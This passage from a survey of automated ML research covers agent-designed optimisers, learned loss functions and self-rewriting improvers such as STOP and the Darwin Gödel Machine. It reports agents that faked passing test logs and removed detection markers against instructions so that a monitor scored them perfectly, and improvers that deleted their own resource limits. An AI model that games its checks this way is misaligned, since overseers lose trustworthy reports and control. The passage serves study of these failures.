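The fairest tests show a much smaller gain. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) tuned 11 optimisers separately on language models of 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters. It found that many earlier papers had compared their new optimisers with a badly tuned AdamW. Changing only the learning rate in one widely copied recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast, a gain as large as many of those claimed for new optimisers. No optimiser was more than 1.4 times as fast as a properly tuned AdamW, and Muon's speedup fell to about 1.1 times at 1.2 billion parameters. Lion was about as fast as AdamW.

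Giving every optimiser the same settings doesn't make a test fair either. Lion's best weight decay was about 0.6 and AdamW's about 0.1, so a shared value handicaps one of them. Rankings also changed late in training as the learning rate fell, so Wen and colleagues recommend comparing only finished runs.

Their extrapolation predicted that Muon would fall slightly behind AdamW at 7 billion parameters, but this prediction may not hold for newer versions. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026) found a similar 10% gain for ordinary Muon at 1.2 billion parameters, and a 20% to 30% gain for MuonH, a variant that holds the size of weight matrices fixed. MuonH's lead grew with longer training. It also finished ahead of AdamW at 8 billion parameters, although people had picked the settings for both runs by hand.

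The answer also depends on how speed is measured. In *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026), Muon beat AdamW in all 20 paired tests with equal data, but AdamW led on language models when the two were compared by training time. Muon's calculations took more than half of that time. The tests used small models and a basic implementation, and Wen and colleagues cite work that cuts the overhead to under 10%. Muon was also more sensitive to poor tuning. With one randomly chosen setting, it fell short of the best result by an average of 13.7%, compared with 7.5% for AdamW.

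### Optimisers written by language-model agents

Language-model agents have improved on Muon in several studies, mostly by modifying it. In *The Agentic Researcher* (2026), an agent ran more than 40 experiments, changing one thing at a time. Its best version normalised the averaged gradient before orthogonalising it and lowered perplexity by about 5% compared with Muon and 8% compared with AdamW.

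Li, Feng and colleagues (2026) reached a similar idea by a different method in *OPTScientist*. Their agents wrote optimisers in a small special-purpose language, so a compiler could reject invalid ones before training. The best optimiser, RS-MR, normalises each row before orthogonalising and then weakens updates that disagree with recent gradients. A language model with 1.1 billion parameters reached 0.7984 bits per byte when trained with RS-MR, 0.57% better than the 0.8029 it reached with Muon.

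The 0.57% lead is hard to trust. The optimisers shared the same data, batch size and number of steps, but this doesn't replace tuning each one. AdamW finished 12% behind Muon, a much wider gap than tuned comparisons suggest, so its settings were probably poor. Muon's may have been poor too, in which case better settings could erase the lead.

An agent can also change the rule while the model trains. OPAL, the system in *Reactive Optimizers* (Bai, Liang and colleagues, 2026), inspects the progress of a run and rewrites the optimiser's code in response. It matched or beat selected fixed recipes that nobody had tuned for the task. This approach combines readable code with some of VeLO's flexibility, but it requires repeated calls to a large model.

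OPAL starts each run with no lessons from earlier ones. *RSI-Opt* (Lu, Sun and Lin, 2026) added a second agent, the meta-agent, which studies finished runs and revises the first agent's prompt, written advice and code library. The meta-agent warned the first agent against mistaking the brief drop in loss after a learning-rate cut for lasting progress, another form of short-horizon bias. It also tried Muon on its own miniature image generator, found that it helped, and passed on the idea. The score on the full-size task then roughly doubled.

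Scores here are in standard deviations above each task's default recipe. With Claude Opus 5.5 as the first agent, five generations of lessons raised the average score on the three practice tasks from 10.5 to 14.3, but the average on six unseen tasks fell slightly, from 5.2 to 4.9. GPT-6.1 started much lower on the unseen tasks, and the same lessons raised its average from 0.8 to 4.3.

The lessons also became more specialised. With Opus 5.5, performance on the unseen machine-learning tasks peaked after one generation and ended slightly below that of an agent with no lessons. Running the library's optimiser without an agent to adapt it cut one image model's accuracy to 35%, from 56% with the default recipe.

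Each generation inherits the previous one's lessons, but the meta-agent's instructions and the language model's weights stay fixed. Lu and colleagues also point out that they did not test whether inheriting lessons works better than starting afresh each time with the same budget.

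## Systems that redesign their loss function

Searches for architectures and optimisers can compare their candidates with a score that the candidates leave alone. Autoresearch, for example, measured every edit in bits per byte. A level-five change alters the score itself, so a lower loss no longer means a better network. If a search could choose any loss and judged each one by its own value, it would soon settle on this:

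```python
def loss(output, target):
    return 0
```

These two lines give every network a perfect score. The gradient is always zero, so the heater's weight stays at 1, and the network keeps predicting a rise of 2 degrees when the true rise is 6. Replacing the 0 with `output ** 2` doesn't help, because training then drives the weight to 0, where the loss is again perfect and the network predicts no rise at any notch.

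The values of different loss functions can't be compared, even when the functions are sensible. With a weight of 2.5, the network's prediction at notch 2 is off by 1 degree. The same network then has a loss of 0.5 if the loss is half the squared error, and 1 if it is the absolute error.

The improver therefore needs a second measure, the outer criterion, that the search can't edit. For the heater, this could be the average error in degrees at several notches after training. Some systems also revise the outer criterion, but then something else has to evaluate the revisions.

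The loss stands in for the criterion and gives the optimiser the slope it needs at every step. Many criteria can't do this because they provide only a number at the end. For example, a game's final score doesn't show which weights to change.

### A neural network as the loss

Most research on automated loss design concerns reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards instead of right answers. The agent's policy is the network that picks its actions, and its return is the total reward it collects. Return is a natural criterion, but the weights affect it only through the environment, so its slope with respect to the weights isn't directly available. People have designed many losses to get around this, including those of the widely used algorithms PPO and DDPG.

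In *Improving Generalization in Meta Reinforcement Learning using Learned Objectives*, Kirsch, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2019) trained a network to serve as the loss function. Their system, MetaGenRL, uses a recurrent network with about 15,000 weights that processes an episode backwards, so it has already processed an action's consequences when it reaches the action. At each step, the network receives the reward, the action taken, the action the current policy would take, the time and estimates of future reward. The loss is the sum of the network's outputs.

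To train this network, MetaGenRL uses a critic, another network that estimates the return an action will lead to. The process repeats four steps:

1. Each agent acts in its environment, and its critic learns from the results.
2. The optimiser changes the policy to reduce the learned loss.
3. The critic estimates how good the updated policy's actions are.
4. The chain rule carries this estimate back through the policy update to the weights of the loss, and the optimiser adjusts them so that later updates raise the estimate more.

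A version for the heater would use the loss ½ × (output − *a*)², where *a* is adjustable and only the criterion uses the right answer. If *a* is 4, one training step moves the weight from 1 to 1.4, and the prediction rises to 2.8. A larger *a* would have brought the prediction closer to the right answer, 6, so *a* goes up.

Judging the loss after a single step, however, again risks short-horizon bias. The best *a* for the first step is 12, which moves the weight straight to 3, but further training would move it on to 6. MetaGenRL is partly protected because its agents keep training while the loss changes, so the critics evaluate the loss at many stages. Evaluating it after five steps instead of one made the results worse, possibly because the critic's estimates are less reliable further from the current policy.

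Kirsch and colleagues then froze the loss and used it to train new agents in other environments. The table shows returns in environments that were not among the four used to train the loss.

| New environment | MetaGenRL | PPO | DDPG (improved version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, a running robot | 3,106 | 1,455 | 8,315 |
| Hopper, a one-legged robot | 2,452 | 1,894 | 2,718 |
| Lunar lander | −148 | 187 | 288 |

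The learned loss clearly carried over to two unfamiliar robots, but it failed on the lander, and DDPG did better on all three. Keeping the loss separate from the policy seems to have helped the loss transfer. RL², an earlier method that puts the policy and the learning rule in one network, scored 5 on Hopper after training on two other environments, while MetaGenRL scored 2,363 after training on the same two.

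### DiscoRL

DiscoRL, from Google DeepMind, applied the idea on a much larger scale (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025, *disco rl*). A "meta-network", which starts with random weights, defines the loss for both the agent's policy and its predictions. Many agents learn using this loss, each in its own environment, and the outer process adjusts the meta-network to improve their performance.

Human-designed methods specify what an agent should predict, such as the future reward from an action. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh et al., 2020) called it an open question whether a search could find alternatives to such basic concepts. DiscoRL's agents make extra predictions with no assigned meaning, and the meta-network determines what these predictions come to represent. Some anticipated large rewards, and others anticipated how varied the agent's choices would soon be.

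According to Gaspard (2026), in *GREMLIN*, one version, Disco57, learned from 57 Atari games and needed about 600 million steps per game, or 34.2 billion in total, to reach its best result. A later version, Disco103, learned from 103 games and used 2,048 TPU cores for 60 hours.

Oh and colleagues tested Disco57 on two collections of games not used in its training, ProcGen and DMLab-30. They then added those collections to the training set for Disco103, and tested both versions on three more unseen games, Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban. DiscoRL beat or came close to the best existing methods on several benchmarks, and it improved as the number and variety of training games increased. For Disco103, only the results on Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban show whether the rule generalises, because its training included the other games.

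A strong result on these benchmarks doesn't make the rule better everywhere. Gaspard compared Disco103 with DQN, a human-designed algorithm from 2015, on six small tasks. Disco103 had the higher average return on the Atari games Q*bert and Seaquest, and DQN did on the other four tasks. The agents were small networks that read the game's memory instead of its images, and they trained for 4 million steps, so the conditions were far from DeepMind's.

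Gaspard also used DiscoRL's method to train a new rule from scratch, with 16 random neural networks as environments instead of human-designed games. After 224.8 million steps, agents trained with this rule outscored agents trained with the random starting rule on all 26 test games, but DQN still outscored the new rule's agents on all six human-designed tasks. Generated environments can therefore provide useful experience for learning a loss, though a single short run can't show how good a rule this approach could produce.

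### Curiosity programs

The training signal can also be a program found by search. In *Meta-learning curiosity algorithms*, Alet, Schneider and colleagues (2020) searched for programs that reward an agent for exploring, so that it has something to learn from before it finds any real reward. Each program supplies the reward that PPO trains on and the loss for any networks inside the program. PPO's formula stays fixed, so this is only partly a level-five change. Unlike OMNI-EPIC's reward functions, which defined new tasks, these programs leave the task and its real reward unchanged.

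Programs could have up to seven operations. Before running any, the system removed duplicates and every program whose loss a network could minimise while ignoring its input, as with `output ** 2`. About 52,000 programs remained. The system tested half of them in 13 GPU-days, giving priority to programs whose operations resembled those of earlier successes. It scored each program by how many different squares an agent visited in a simple grid world.

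The best program, FAST, uses only five operations. It trains a network to predict the agent's last action from the situation that followed, and gives a large reward when the prediction changes a lot from one situation to the next. Thirteen of the top 16 programs were variants of FAST.

A second search found a formula for combining the curiosity reward *i* with the real reward *r*:

training reward = [(1 + *i* − *t*/*T*) × *i* + (*t*/*T*) × *r*] / (1 + *i*)

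*t* is the current step and *T* is the last. The training reward is exactly *i* at the start and, if *i* is small, close to *r* by the end. The agent trains on a changing mixture of the two, while the outer criterion is real reward alone. The 16 best programs did about as well as published human-designed methods on two simulated robots, whose tasks were much longer than the grid world's.

### DiscoPOP

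Lu, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models*, had a language model write the loss. The loss was for preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of answers where a person preferred one to the other. For each pair, the training code calculates

*x* = β × [log(new/old probability of the preferred answer) − log(new/old probability of the rejected answer)]

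"Old" refers to the model before this stage of training, and β is a setting that was 0.05 in the search. Every pair starts at *x* = 0, and *x* rises as the model shifts towards the preferred answer. The standard human-designed loss, DPO, is log(1 + e⁻ˣ), which always falls as *x* rises.

GPT-4 received several known losses and their scores, then wrote a new one as code. If the code passed some basic checks, the system used it to train a model with 7 billion parameters, and GPT-4 graded that model's answers on a set of conversations called MT-Bench. The score went back into the prompt for the next proposal. After about 100 losses, the researchers singled out one that they named DiscoPOP:

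*f*(*x*) = (1 − *s*) × log(1 + e⁻ˣ) + *s* × e⁻ˣ, where *s* = 1/(1 + e⁻²⁰ˣ)

The switch *s* goes from nearly 0 to nearly 1 as *x* passes through zero. The loss is therefore almost identical to DPO's when *x* is well below zero and almost purely exponential when *x* is well above it. The exponential is higher, so the loss has to rise as it changes from one to the other.

| *x* | DPO | DiscoPOP |
|---|---|---|
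| −1 | 1.313 | 1.313 |
| −0.12 | 0.755 | 0.786 |
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.847 |
| 0.07 | 0.659 | 0.878 |
| 1 | 0.313 | 0.368 |

The DiscoPOP loss has a dip near −0.12 and a hump near 0.07, and every pair starts at zero, on the slope between them. Trained alone, a pair would move down into the dip, making the rejected answer relatively more likely. Past the hump, training makes the preferred answer relatively more likely instead. Because all the pairs share the model's weights, updates for other pairs can push a pair over the hump. Lu and colleagues suggest that this region might help by adding randomness or creating a curriculum, but they didn't establish why the loss works.

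The loss function's shape helps explain a failure at β = 0.01, when a model that was supposed to write positive film reviews got stuck in training and wrote mostly negative ones. The researchers suspect that it was caught in the dip. At that setting, a pair passes the hump only when the preferred answer has become more than a thousand times as likely relative to the rejected one, compared with about four times at β = 0.05. At β = 2.5 and above, training broke down completely.

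GPT-4 did not improve during this process because the losses trained a different model. Lu and colleagues suggest that the trained models could write the next losses themselves, which would bring the process closer to recursion.

### Gains on a second test

Judging losses by an outer criterion rules out the loss that always returns 0, but the search can still select a loss that does well only on that criterion. The top scorer in the DiscoPOP search was another loss, DBAQL, with 7.978 out of 10 on MT-Bench, compared with 7.916 for DiscoPOP and 7.888 for DPO. On AlpacaEval, a separate test of how often a judge prefers a model's answers to GPT-4's, DBAQL scored 10.68%, below both DPO at 11.23% and DiscoPOP at 13.21%.

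DiscoPOP's lead is also uncertain. Each of these percentages has a standard error of about one point. An official DPO model scored 14.73% after a correction for answer length, almost the same as DiscoPOP's 14.78%. The researchers chose DiscoPOP partly for its results on the additional tests, so those tests were not fully independent.

The DiscoPOP search tested every loss on the final task, which takes a lot of compute. *Meta-Learning Objectives for Preference Optimization* (2024) instead learned a loss on simulated robots, then applied it to language models. This avoids training a language model for every candidate loss, but relies on the loss transferring well.

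Stronger language models haven't removed the problem. In *Discovered, Not Designed*, Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 edit the loss of GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method for language models, and the rule that filters its training examples. The best edit raised the score by 32.35% in the search, but this was an increase from about 11 to 15 problems solved out of 408. On a larger model and a different set of problems, the best gain was 6.64%. On 632 further coding tasks, the best candidate solved 23.10%, slightly less than the unmodified method's 23.26%.

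*RLDISCOVER* (Li, Ge and colleagues, 2026) reports broader gains. A language model rewrote up to five parts of standard reinforcement-learning programs, including the losses, and returns improved on all 26 combinations of task and algorithm. The median gains were 39.8%, 83.6% and 32.1% for three families of algorithm. Much of the improvement came from fixing weak starting code. When the model instead started from established open-source programs on nine of the tasks, the median gain was 2.6%, although three tasks still improved by 20% or more.

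The measurements were also noisy. On one robot task, the same evolved program scored 2.9, 2,887.3 and 3.9 with three random seeds. Li and colleagues saved compute by running brief tests first and fully training only five finalists. They estimate that this took 87 GPU-hours for 230 candidates, compared with 1,330 for fully training them all. They acknowledge that this method can discard algorithms that start slowly.

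### What people can read in a loss

The RLDiscover programs are readable enough to show what the search changed. In 16 of the 17 winning programs for SAC, a robust loss, which limits the effect of large errors, replaced the critic's squared error. The same change appeared in all five winners for PPO and three of the four for DQN, the other two algorithm families. Robust losses are well known, so this is another case of agents reusing familiar parts, but the agreement between separate searches suggests the change is useful.

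Reading the code also helped when a search stalled. On a four-legged robot task, the winning SAC program improved the return by only 1.4%. Three of its five parts were unchanged and it still used squared error, so Li and colleagues concluded that the search had explored too little. They restarted it from a better program and gained 27.3%. Another winning program did badly on most other tasks, and they traced this to step counts written directly into its code.

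A learned loss has no such lines to inspect. Kirsch and colleagues say it is difficult to tell whether MetaGenRL's network uses known techniques for reducing noise, so they had to remove inputs and watch the results. The loss still worked without the time input, but agents made no meaningful progress without the estimates of future reward.

Luo (2026), in *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, ran similar experiments on Disco103, a rule that carries a memory from one update to the next. On Catch, a simple game, the rule worked with rewards from a thousandth to a thousand times their normal size. With the memory held at zero, it no longer worked for rewards below normal size. The experiments show that the rule needs its memory to handle small rewards in Catch, but they don't show how the network uses it.

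A readable loss can still be hard to understand. Researchers can calculate the slope of DiscoPOP but haven't explained its advantage, and Alet and colleagues struggled to understand what their second type of curiosity program did. Readability also doesn't determine which kind of loss works better. Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025) noted a severe lack of comparisons between methods of this kind in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*

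### Loss, criterion and goals

A system that rewrites its loss function has not necessarily chosen its own goals. Three different things are easy to confuse here.

| | What it is | In the DiscoPOP search | What determines it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training loss | The formula the optimiser tries to reduce | *f*(*x*) on pairs of answers | GPT-4 writes it |
| Outer criterion | The measure for choosing between losses | The MT-Bench score | The researchers choose it |
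| Acquired goals | What the trained model tends to pursue when it acts | Unknown without further tests | The loss, the data, the architecture and chance in training, together |

The optimiser reduces the loss, but the trained model need not aim for low loss or even represent the loss. Suppose an agent earns a point for reaching the exit of a maze, and every exit in training is green. One policy might head for exits and another for green objects. They would behave identically in these mazes, so they would get the same rewards, loss and score on a criterion that counts successes. They would behave differently in a maze with a green dead end.

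Changing the loss can still change what the model learns. Suppose the heater is unreliable, and notch 2 gives rises of 6, 6 and 12 degrees. With squared error the network learns to predict the average, 8, while with absolute error it learns the middle value, 6. Similarly, changing a preference loss might give some pairs less influence. If many pairs about refusing dangerous requests got stuck in DiscoPOP's dip, for instance, the model could learn less from them.

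But the new formula alone isn't enough to tell what goals the trained model will have. A change that only speeds up learning might leave the goals as they were, and different data can change them while the loss stays the same. A better score on the criterion isn't enough either. A model that scores higher with GPT-4 as judge may be more helpful, or it may have learned to write the kind of answer GPT-4 rates highly. AlpacaEval corrects for length because length can affect which answer its judge picks.

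To find out whether a new loss has changed a model's goals, an assessor can train one model with the old loss and one with the new on the same data, then test both in situations where the possible goals would lead to different actions, like the maze with the green dead end. These tests matter more if each model helps train the next, because small changes in goals could build up over generations.

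## Systems that rewrite the program that improves them

The DiscoPOP search rewrote a loss function and autoresearch rewrites a training script, but neither changes the human-written program that runs the search. A system that rewrites its own improver needs a way to tell whether the new improver is better. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, set the strictest condition. The machine may rewrite any of its software, including the part that decides on rewrites, but only after proving that the rewrite will help.

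### The proof condition

A Gödel machine starts with two programs, one that works on its tasks and one that searches for proofs. The proof searcher has axioms that describe the hardware, the resources each operation uses, the machine's starting code and whatever its designers know about the environment. Another axiom defines utility, for example as the expected total reward over the rest of the machine's lifetime.

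The searcher generates replacement programs and tries to prove a theorem about each one. Only a few fixed instructions can extend a proof, and none of them can add an invalid step. The machine hands control to a replacement once it has proved this:

*u*(switch at time *t*) > *u*(do not switch at time *t*)

Here *u* is expected utility. The replacement may then overwrite everything, including the proof searcher.

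The right-hand side, the value of not switching, already includes any better rewrite the machine might find later, because a machine that doesn't switch keeps searching. If waiting were worth more than switching, the theorem would be false, and a machine with consistent axioms couldn't prove it. Schmidhuber therefore calls each switch "globally optimal", although this holds only relative to the axioms, utility function and searcher the machine started with. The same reasoning removes the need for a second program to supervise the first, because the utility of a rewrite includes its effects on all later rewrites.

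The machine doesn't have to calculate either utility, only to show which is larger. Schmidhuber's example is a rewrite that doubles the speed of one of the proof searcher's subroutines. If making the change takes a negligible part of the machine's lifetime, the proof may be easy.

### Why no practical system meets it

A proof of this kind is simple for the heater program. Each training step multiplies the error in the weight by 1 − η*x*², where η is the learning rate and *x* is the notch. At notch 2, a rate of 0.1 leaves 60% of the error and a rate of 0.25 leaves none, so 0.25 is provably better. But the proof holds only if `room` describes the world completely. A real room has draughts and open doors, and the axioms would have to cover them.

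A language-model agent is far harder to describe. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, give the example of adding a test-running tool to a coding agent. The tool looks useful, but its effect depends on the model's training and the task. A tool designed for one set-up may confuse the agent in another. A proof that the tool helps would need axioms that predict how a model with billions of weights will behave when using it on unseen tasks.

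The search is also too slow. Schmidhuber's searcher gives each proof-writing program a share of time that shrinks with the program's length. If the language has 10 instructions, a program of 20 instructions gets about 1/10²⁰ of the time, so the search takes roughly 10²⁰ times as long as running that program alone. Schmidhuber's optimality result for the searcher holds only up to constant factors like this one.

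Even with unlimited computing power, the Gödel machine would have to ignore some rewrites that would help. Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and the machine makes only the rewrites it can prove useful. In practice, engineers adopt changes that pass a test without proving anything about them, so Schmidhuber is wrong to reply that people can't do much about unprovable improvements either. The systems people have built since also rely on tests, so they give up the guarantee that each change is an improvement.

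### STOP: an improver applied to itself

Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, started with a short Python program, the seed improver. It takes a piece of code and a function that scores such code, asks a language model for better versions, and returns the one with the highest score. The seed improver is itself a piece of code, so it can work on itself:

Iₜ = Iₜ₋₁(û, Iₜ₋₁, L)

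L is the language model, and û is the meta-utility, the average score an improver achieves on a set of practice tasks. Scoring one candidate improver therefore requires running it on every task.

The main practice task was to learn a hidden rule from labeled 10-bit strings. Each label shows whether the number of ones in certain secret positions is odd, and a few labels are wrong. Over one to three rounds of self-improvement, the improvers' average results on new instances rose with GPT-4 but fell with the weaker models GPT-3.5 and Mixtral. If a model writes a worse improver, it has to use that improver in the next round.

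GPT-4 rewrote the improver to use known search methods, such as genetic algorithms and simulated annealing. One version kept the three best solutions and divided its effort between refining them and trying new ideas, based on which had worked better so far. The researchers tested it on five tasks it had not been optimized on.

| New task | Initial solution | Seed improver | Improved improver |
|---|---|---|---|
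| Satisfying logical formulas (3-SAT) | 0% | 21.2% | 75.1% |
| Splitting a network to cut the most links | 0% | 58.7% | 74.2% |
| Hidden rule without wrong labels | 50.0% | 59.3% | 81.7% |
| String-distance puzzle | 43.9% | 44.3% | 56.7% |
| Assigning facilities to locations | 20.4% | 20.6% | 22.1% |

Both improvers started from the same solution, so the later one was better at improving solutions. Part of its advantage could come from running longer, since it continues until several rounds bring no progress, while the seed improver requests only one batch of solutions.

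Zelikman and colleagues say that this is not full recursive self-improvement because GPT-4 never changed. The scoring and the outer loop also stayed the same. In an early design, the improver's prompt included limits on resource use, but later versions of the improver deleted them, so the researchers moved the limits into the description of the scoring function.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

STOP passes only its latest improver to the next round, so one bad rewrite can spoil the rest of the run. The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps an archive of coding agents instead. It begins with one agent, a language model with a tool for running commands and another for editing files, and repeats four steps:

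1. **Choose a parent.** An agent's chance of selection rises with its score and falls with its number of working offspring. An average agent with no offspring can therefore have a better chance than a strong one with many, and no agent's chance is ever zero.
2. **Edit.** The parent examines logs of its own test results and proposes a new feature. It then receives the proposal as a programming task and adds the feature to a copy of its own code.
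3. **Test.** The new agent attempts 10 benchmark tasks. If it does well enough, it goes on to a larger set.
4. **Store.** The agent joins the archive if its code runs and it can still edit code, even if it scores below its parent.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of tasks on SWE-bench, which uses real problems from software projects, compared with 20.0% for the first agent. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. On the 50 Polyglot tasks that guided the search, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0%, so some of the gain did not carry over to the full benchmark. The SWE-bench figures may be inflated for the same reason, because they also come from tasks that the search used.

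The changes were ordinary software engineering. The first agent could only view or replace whole files, while its descendants could view selected lines and replace a single string. They also made several attempts at a task, used a model to pick the best, and kept a record of what had failed.

Two ablations, which are runs with one component removed, separate the effects of self-editing and the archive. The first removed self-editing by having the original agent make every edit, and scores rose early and then levelled off. The second removed the archive by keeping only the latest working agent, and a poor edit made later progress harder. The full system also made poor edits, and two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent, from rounds 4 and 56, scored below their parents. But it could keep exploring those lines without losing the others.

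The search used Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the first agent solved 19.0% of SWE-bench tasks and the best agent solved 59.5%. With o3-mini, they solved 23.0% and 33.0%. The edits therefore also helped models that weren't used in the search, although the size of the improvement varied a lot between models.

One SWE-bench run took about two weeks. The model's weights, the archive's rules and the procedure for choosing parents stayed fixed throughout. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a future version could rewrite its training script and update the model.

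### An agent that gamed its own measure

Sakana AI built the Darwin Gödel Machine with Jeff Clune's laboratory at the University of British Columbia, and its post *The Darwin Gödel Machine* describes two failures. In the first, instead of running its unit tests, an agent wrote a fake log that showed them passing. The log became part of the agent's context, and the agent carried on as if its code had passed. This could have been a simple error, since language models sometimes invent the output of a tool they haven't used.

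The second failure occurred when the researchers asked the system to fix the problem. They gave it a new score that measured how often agents invented tool output, and the scoring code relied on special markers they had added to detect inventions. Many of the resulting agents did invent less. Some, however, removed the markers, although their instructions explicitly told them not to. The detector then found nothing wrong, and one of these agents got a perfect score.

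This failure is similar to the loss function that always returns 0, except that here the agents were editing their own code. The score was supposed to be outside their control, but it depended on markers they could edit. The search alone would have treated the agent with the perfect score as its best result. The researchers noticed the problem because the archive records every change, which let them compare the code with the score.

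### Hyperagents

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people wrote the procedure that turns test results into an instruction for the next edit, and the agents can't change it. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) argues that this fixed procedure works for coding because an agent that gets better at coding also gets better at editing itself. It wouldn't work for an agent that writes poetry, because getting better at poetry doesn't make the agent better at editing itself.

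Their system combines two agents in one editable program. The task agent carries out the assigned task, and the meta agent rewrites the program, including the meta agent's own code. The researchers ran the system on two tasks outside ordinary software engineering: predicting whether a conference accepted a paper, and writing reward functions for training a simulated robot. The table shows median test scores from five runs.

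| System | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| First agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, customised by people for each task | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents with a fixed meta agent | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |

The first agent scored zero on paper review because its answers were in the wrong format. Random guesses in the right format would score about 0.5, so fixing the format accounts for much of the rise to 0.710. The lead over the customised version is not statistically significant on either task. On Polyglot, hyperagents improved from 8.4% to 26.7%, about as much as the Darwin Gödel Machine. Letting the system edit its own editing procedure therefore replaced manual customisation but didn't clearly beat it.

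The meta agent's changes to its own methods are perhaps more interesting than the scores. It wrote a program to track performance across generations and created a memory for its conclusions and plans. In one entry, it noted that generation 55 was the most accurate reviewer but too harsh, that generation 64 was better balanced, and that a later version should combine them. When an edit made an agent so lenient that it accepted 94% of papers, the meta agent recorded the mistake in memory and corrected for it in the next edit.

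The language model stayed frozen, and the main experiments also kept the tests and the rule for choosing parents fixed. Zhang and colleagues tried letting the system edit that rule, but they describe the results as preliminary.

### Better evidence for each edit

The Darwin Gödel Machine bases each edit on one failed attempt at one task, although its archive contains many others. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mendel Gödel Machine*, use more of this record. Their system chooses among three kinds of edit:

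- Clonal mutation uses one failure, as before.
- Reaction-norm mutation compares the same agent's attempts at different tasks, to find a weakness that recurs.
- Cross-lineage hybridisation compares two agents' attempts at the same task. The agent under repair studies what the other did and adapts the useful behaviour to its own code.

A simplified version of the mathematical model shows why comparing failures helps. Suppose a failed task depends on five parts of an agent's code, one of which is faulty. Editing one of the five at random has a 20% chance of reaching the fault. If a second task fails for the same reason but depends on only two of those parts, editing one of the two at random has a 50% chance. If the failures have different causes, comparing them points to the wrong part of the code. The model does not cover this case because it rests on the assumption that the evidence is sound.

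With the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the agent's Polyglot score rose from 50.8% to 93.3%. The same harness reached 96.9% with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. These scores aren't comparable with the Darwin Gödel Machine's 30.7%, because Qwen solved half the tasks before the search began.

The weights stayed fixed, and people wrote the three kinds of edit and set how often the system used each. The rule for choosing parents came from the Huxley-Gödel Machine, a successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine that scores an agent by the pooled success rate of the agent and all its descendants. In terms of the improver formula, the Mendel machine mostly gives the improver better feedback.

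### When the evaluator changes too

All of these systems kept their tests fixed. In the University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis*, Alex Iacob explains that a fixed test limits how far an agent can improve. Paper writing and proof writing lack even a standard test.

*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) lets the search improve the evaluators as well. The search runs in stages called epochs. Throughout an epoch, the same AI evaluator scores all the agents, so their scores remain comparable. Meanwhile, the search develops rival evaluators and tests them against a fixed set of trusted answers, such as human grades for mathematical proofs. At the end of the epoch, the best rival takes over if it beats the current evaluator. The system then erases every score that depended on the old evaluator, because mixing two standards would make the ranking meaningless.

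The comparison uses a cautious estimate, the 5th percentile of the success rates that fit the results so far. An evaluator that is right 9 times out of 10 gets an estimate of about 64%, while one that is right 80 times out of 100 gets more than 70%. A replacement can still be worse than the evaluator it replaces. If every estimate is within η of the true score, the new evaluator's true score can be up to 2η lower than the old one's, or 6 points lower if the estimates are accurate to within 3 points.

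On DeepSWE, a benchmark of long engineering tasks, the system combined the usual tests with an evolving code reviewer. Using GPT-6 Astra at low reasoning effort, its best agent passed 82.1% of held-out tasks. A similar search with fixed evaluators reached 75.0%, and the model in a basic harness reached 68.8%. At equal cost, the two searches scored about the same, but the one with fixed evaluators then stopped improving. In this run, 83% of the accepted edits changed code that both the coder and the reviewer used, so one edit could improve both.

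Results on tasks without a standard test are harder to interpret. At similar search cost, a panel of four AI reviewers accepted 38.8% of the papers from the writer evolved by the Red Queen search and 21.8% of those from a writer evolved under a fixed reviewer. Without the reviewer that the Red Queen search produced, the figures are 42% and 26%, so the lead doesn't depend on that reviewer. But individual reviewers accepted between 2% and 81% of the Red Queen writer's papers, and no human reviewer read any of them. In proof writing, the two searches tied at similar cost. A longer Red Queen search scored 4.33 out of 7, compared with 4.07 for a human-designed system, but the standard errors were about 0.4 and the search produced fewer perfect proofs.

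Changing the evaluator also let the researchers correct a bias toward AI-written papers. The reviewer from the search with fixed evaluators accepted these papers 1.4 to 1.9 times as often as human-written ones. When the Red Queen search replaced a reviewer, it rewarded new reviewers for rejecting the AI-written papers that the old one had accepted. The resulting reviewer accepted both kinds at similar rates and agreed with 80% of the real decisions, although the biased reviewer was more accurate overall.

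The language models' weights, the scoring and orchestration code, and the trusted answers stayed fixed. Iacob's point about tests therefore applies to the trusted answers instead. Iacob and colleagues acknowledge that such data may limit how good the evaluators can become, and propose adversarial tests like the one for AI-written papers to get past that limit.

### AlphaEvolve's slower loop

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind (2025) announced in May, improves itself less directly. It uses Gemini, Google's language model, to write better algorithms, some of which speed up Gemini's training.

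*Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes a set-up in which a person provides instructions, a starting program and an evaluator. Gemini proposes changes, the evaluator scores them, and the best correct programs go into a database that supplies material for later prompts. The search involves no training, as *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) points out, so Gemini's weights don't change during a run.

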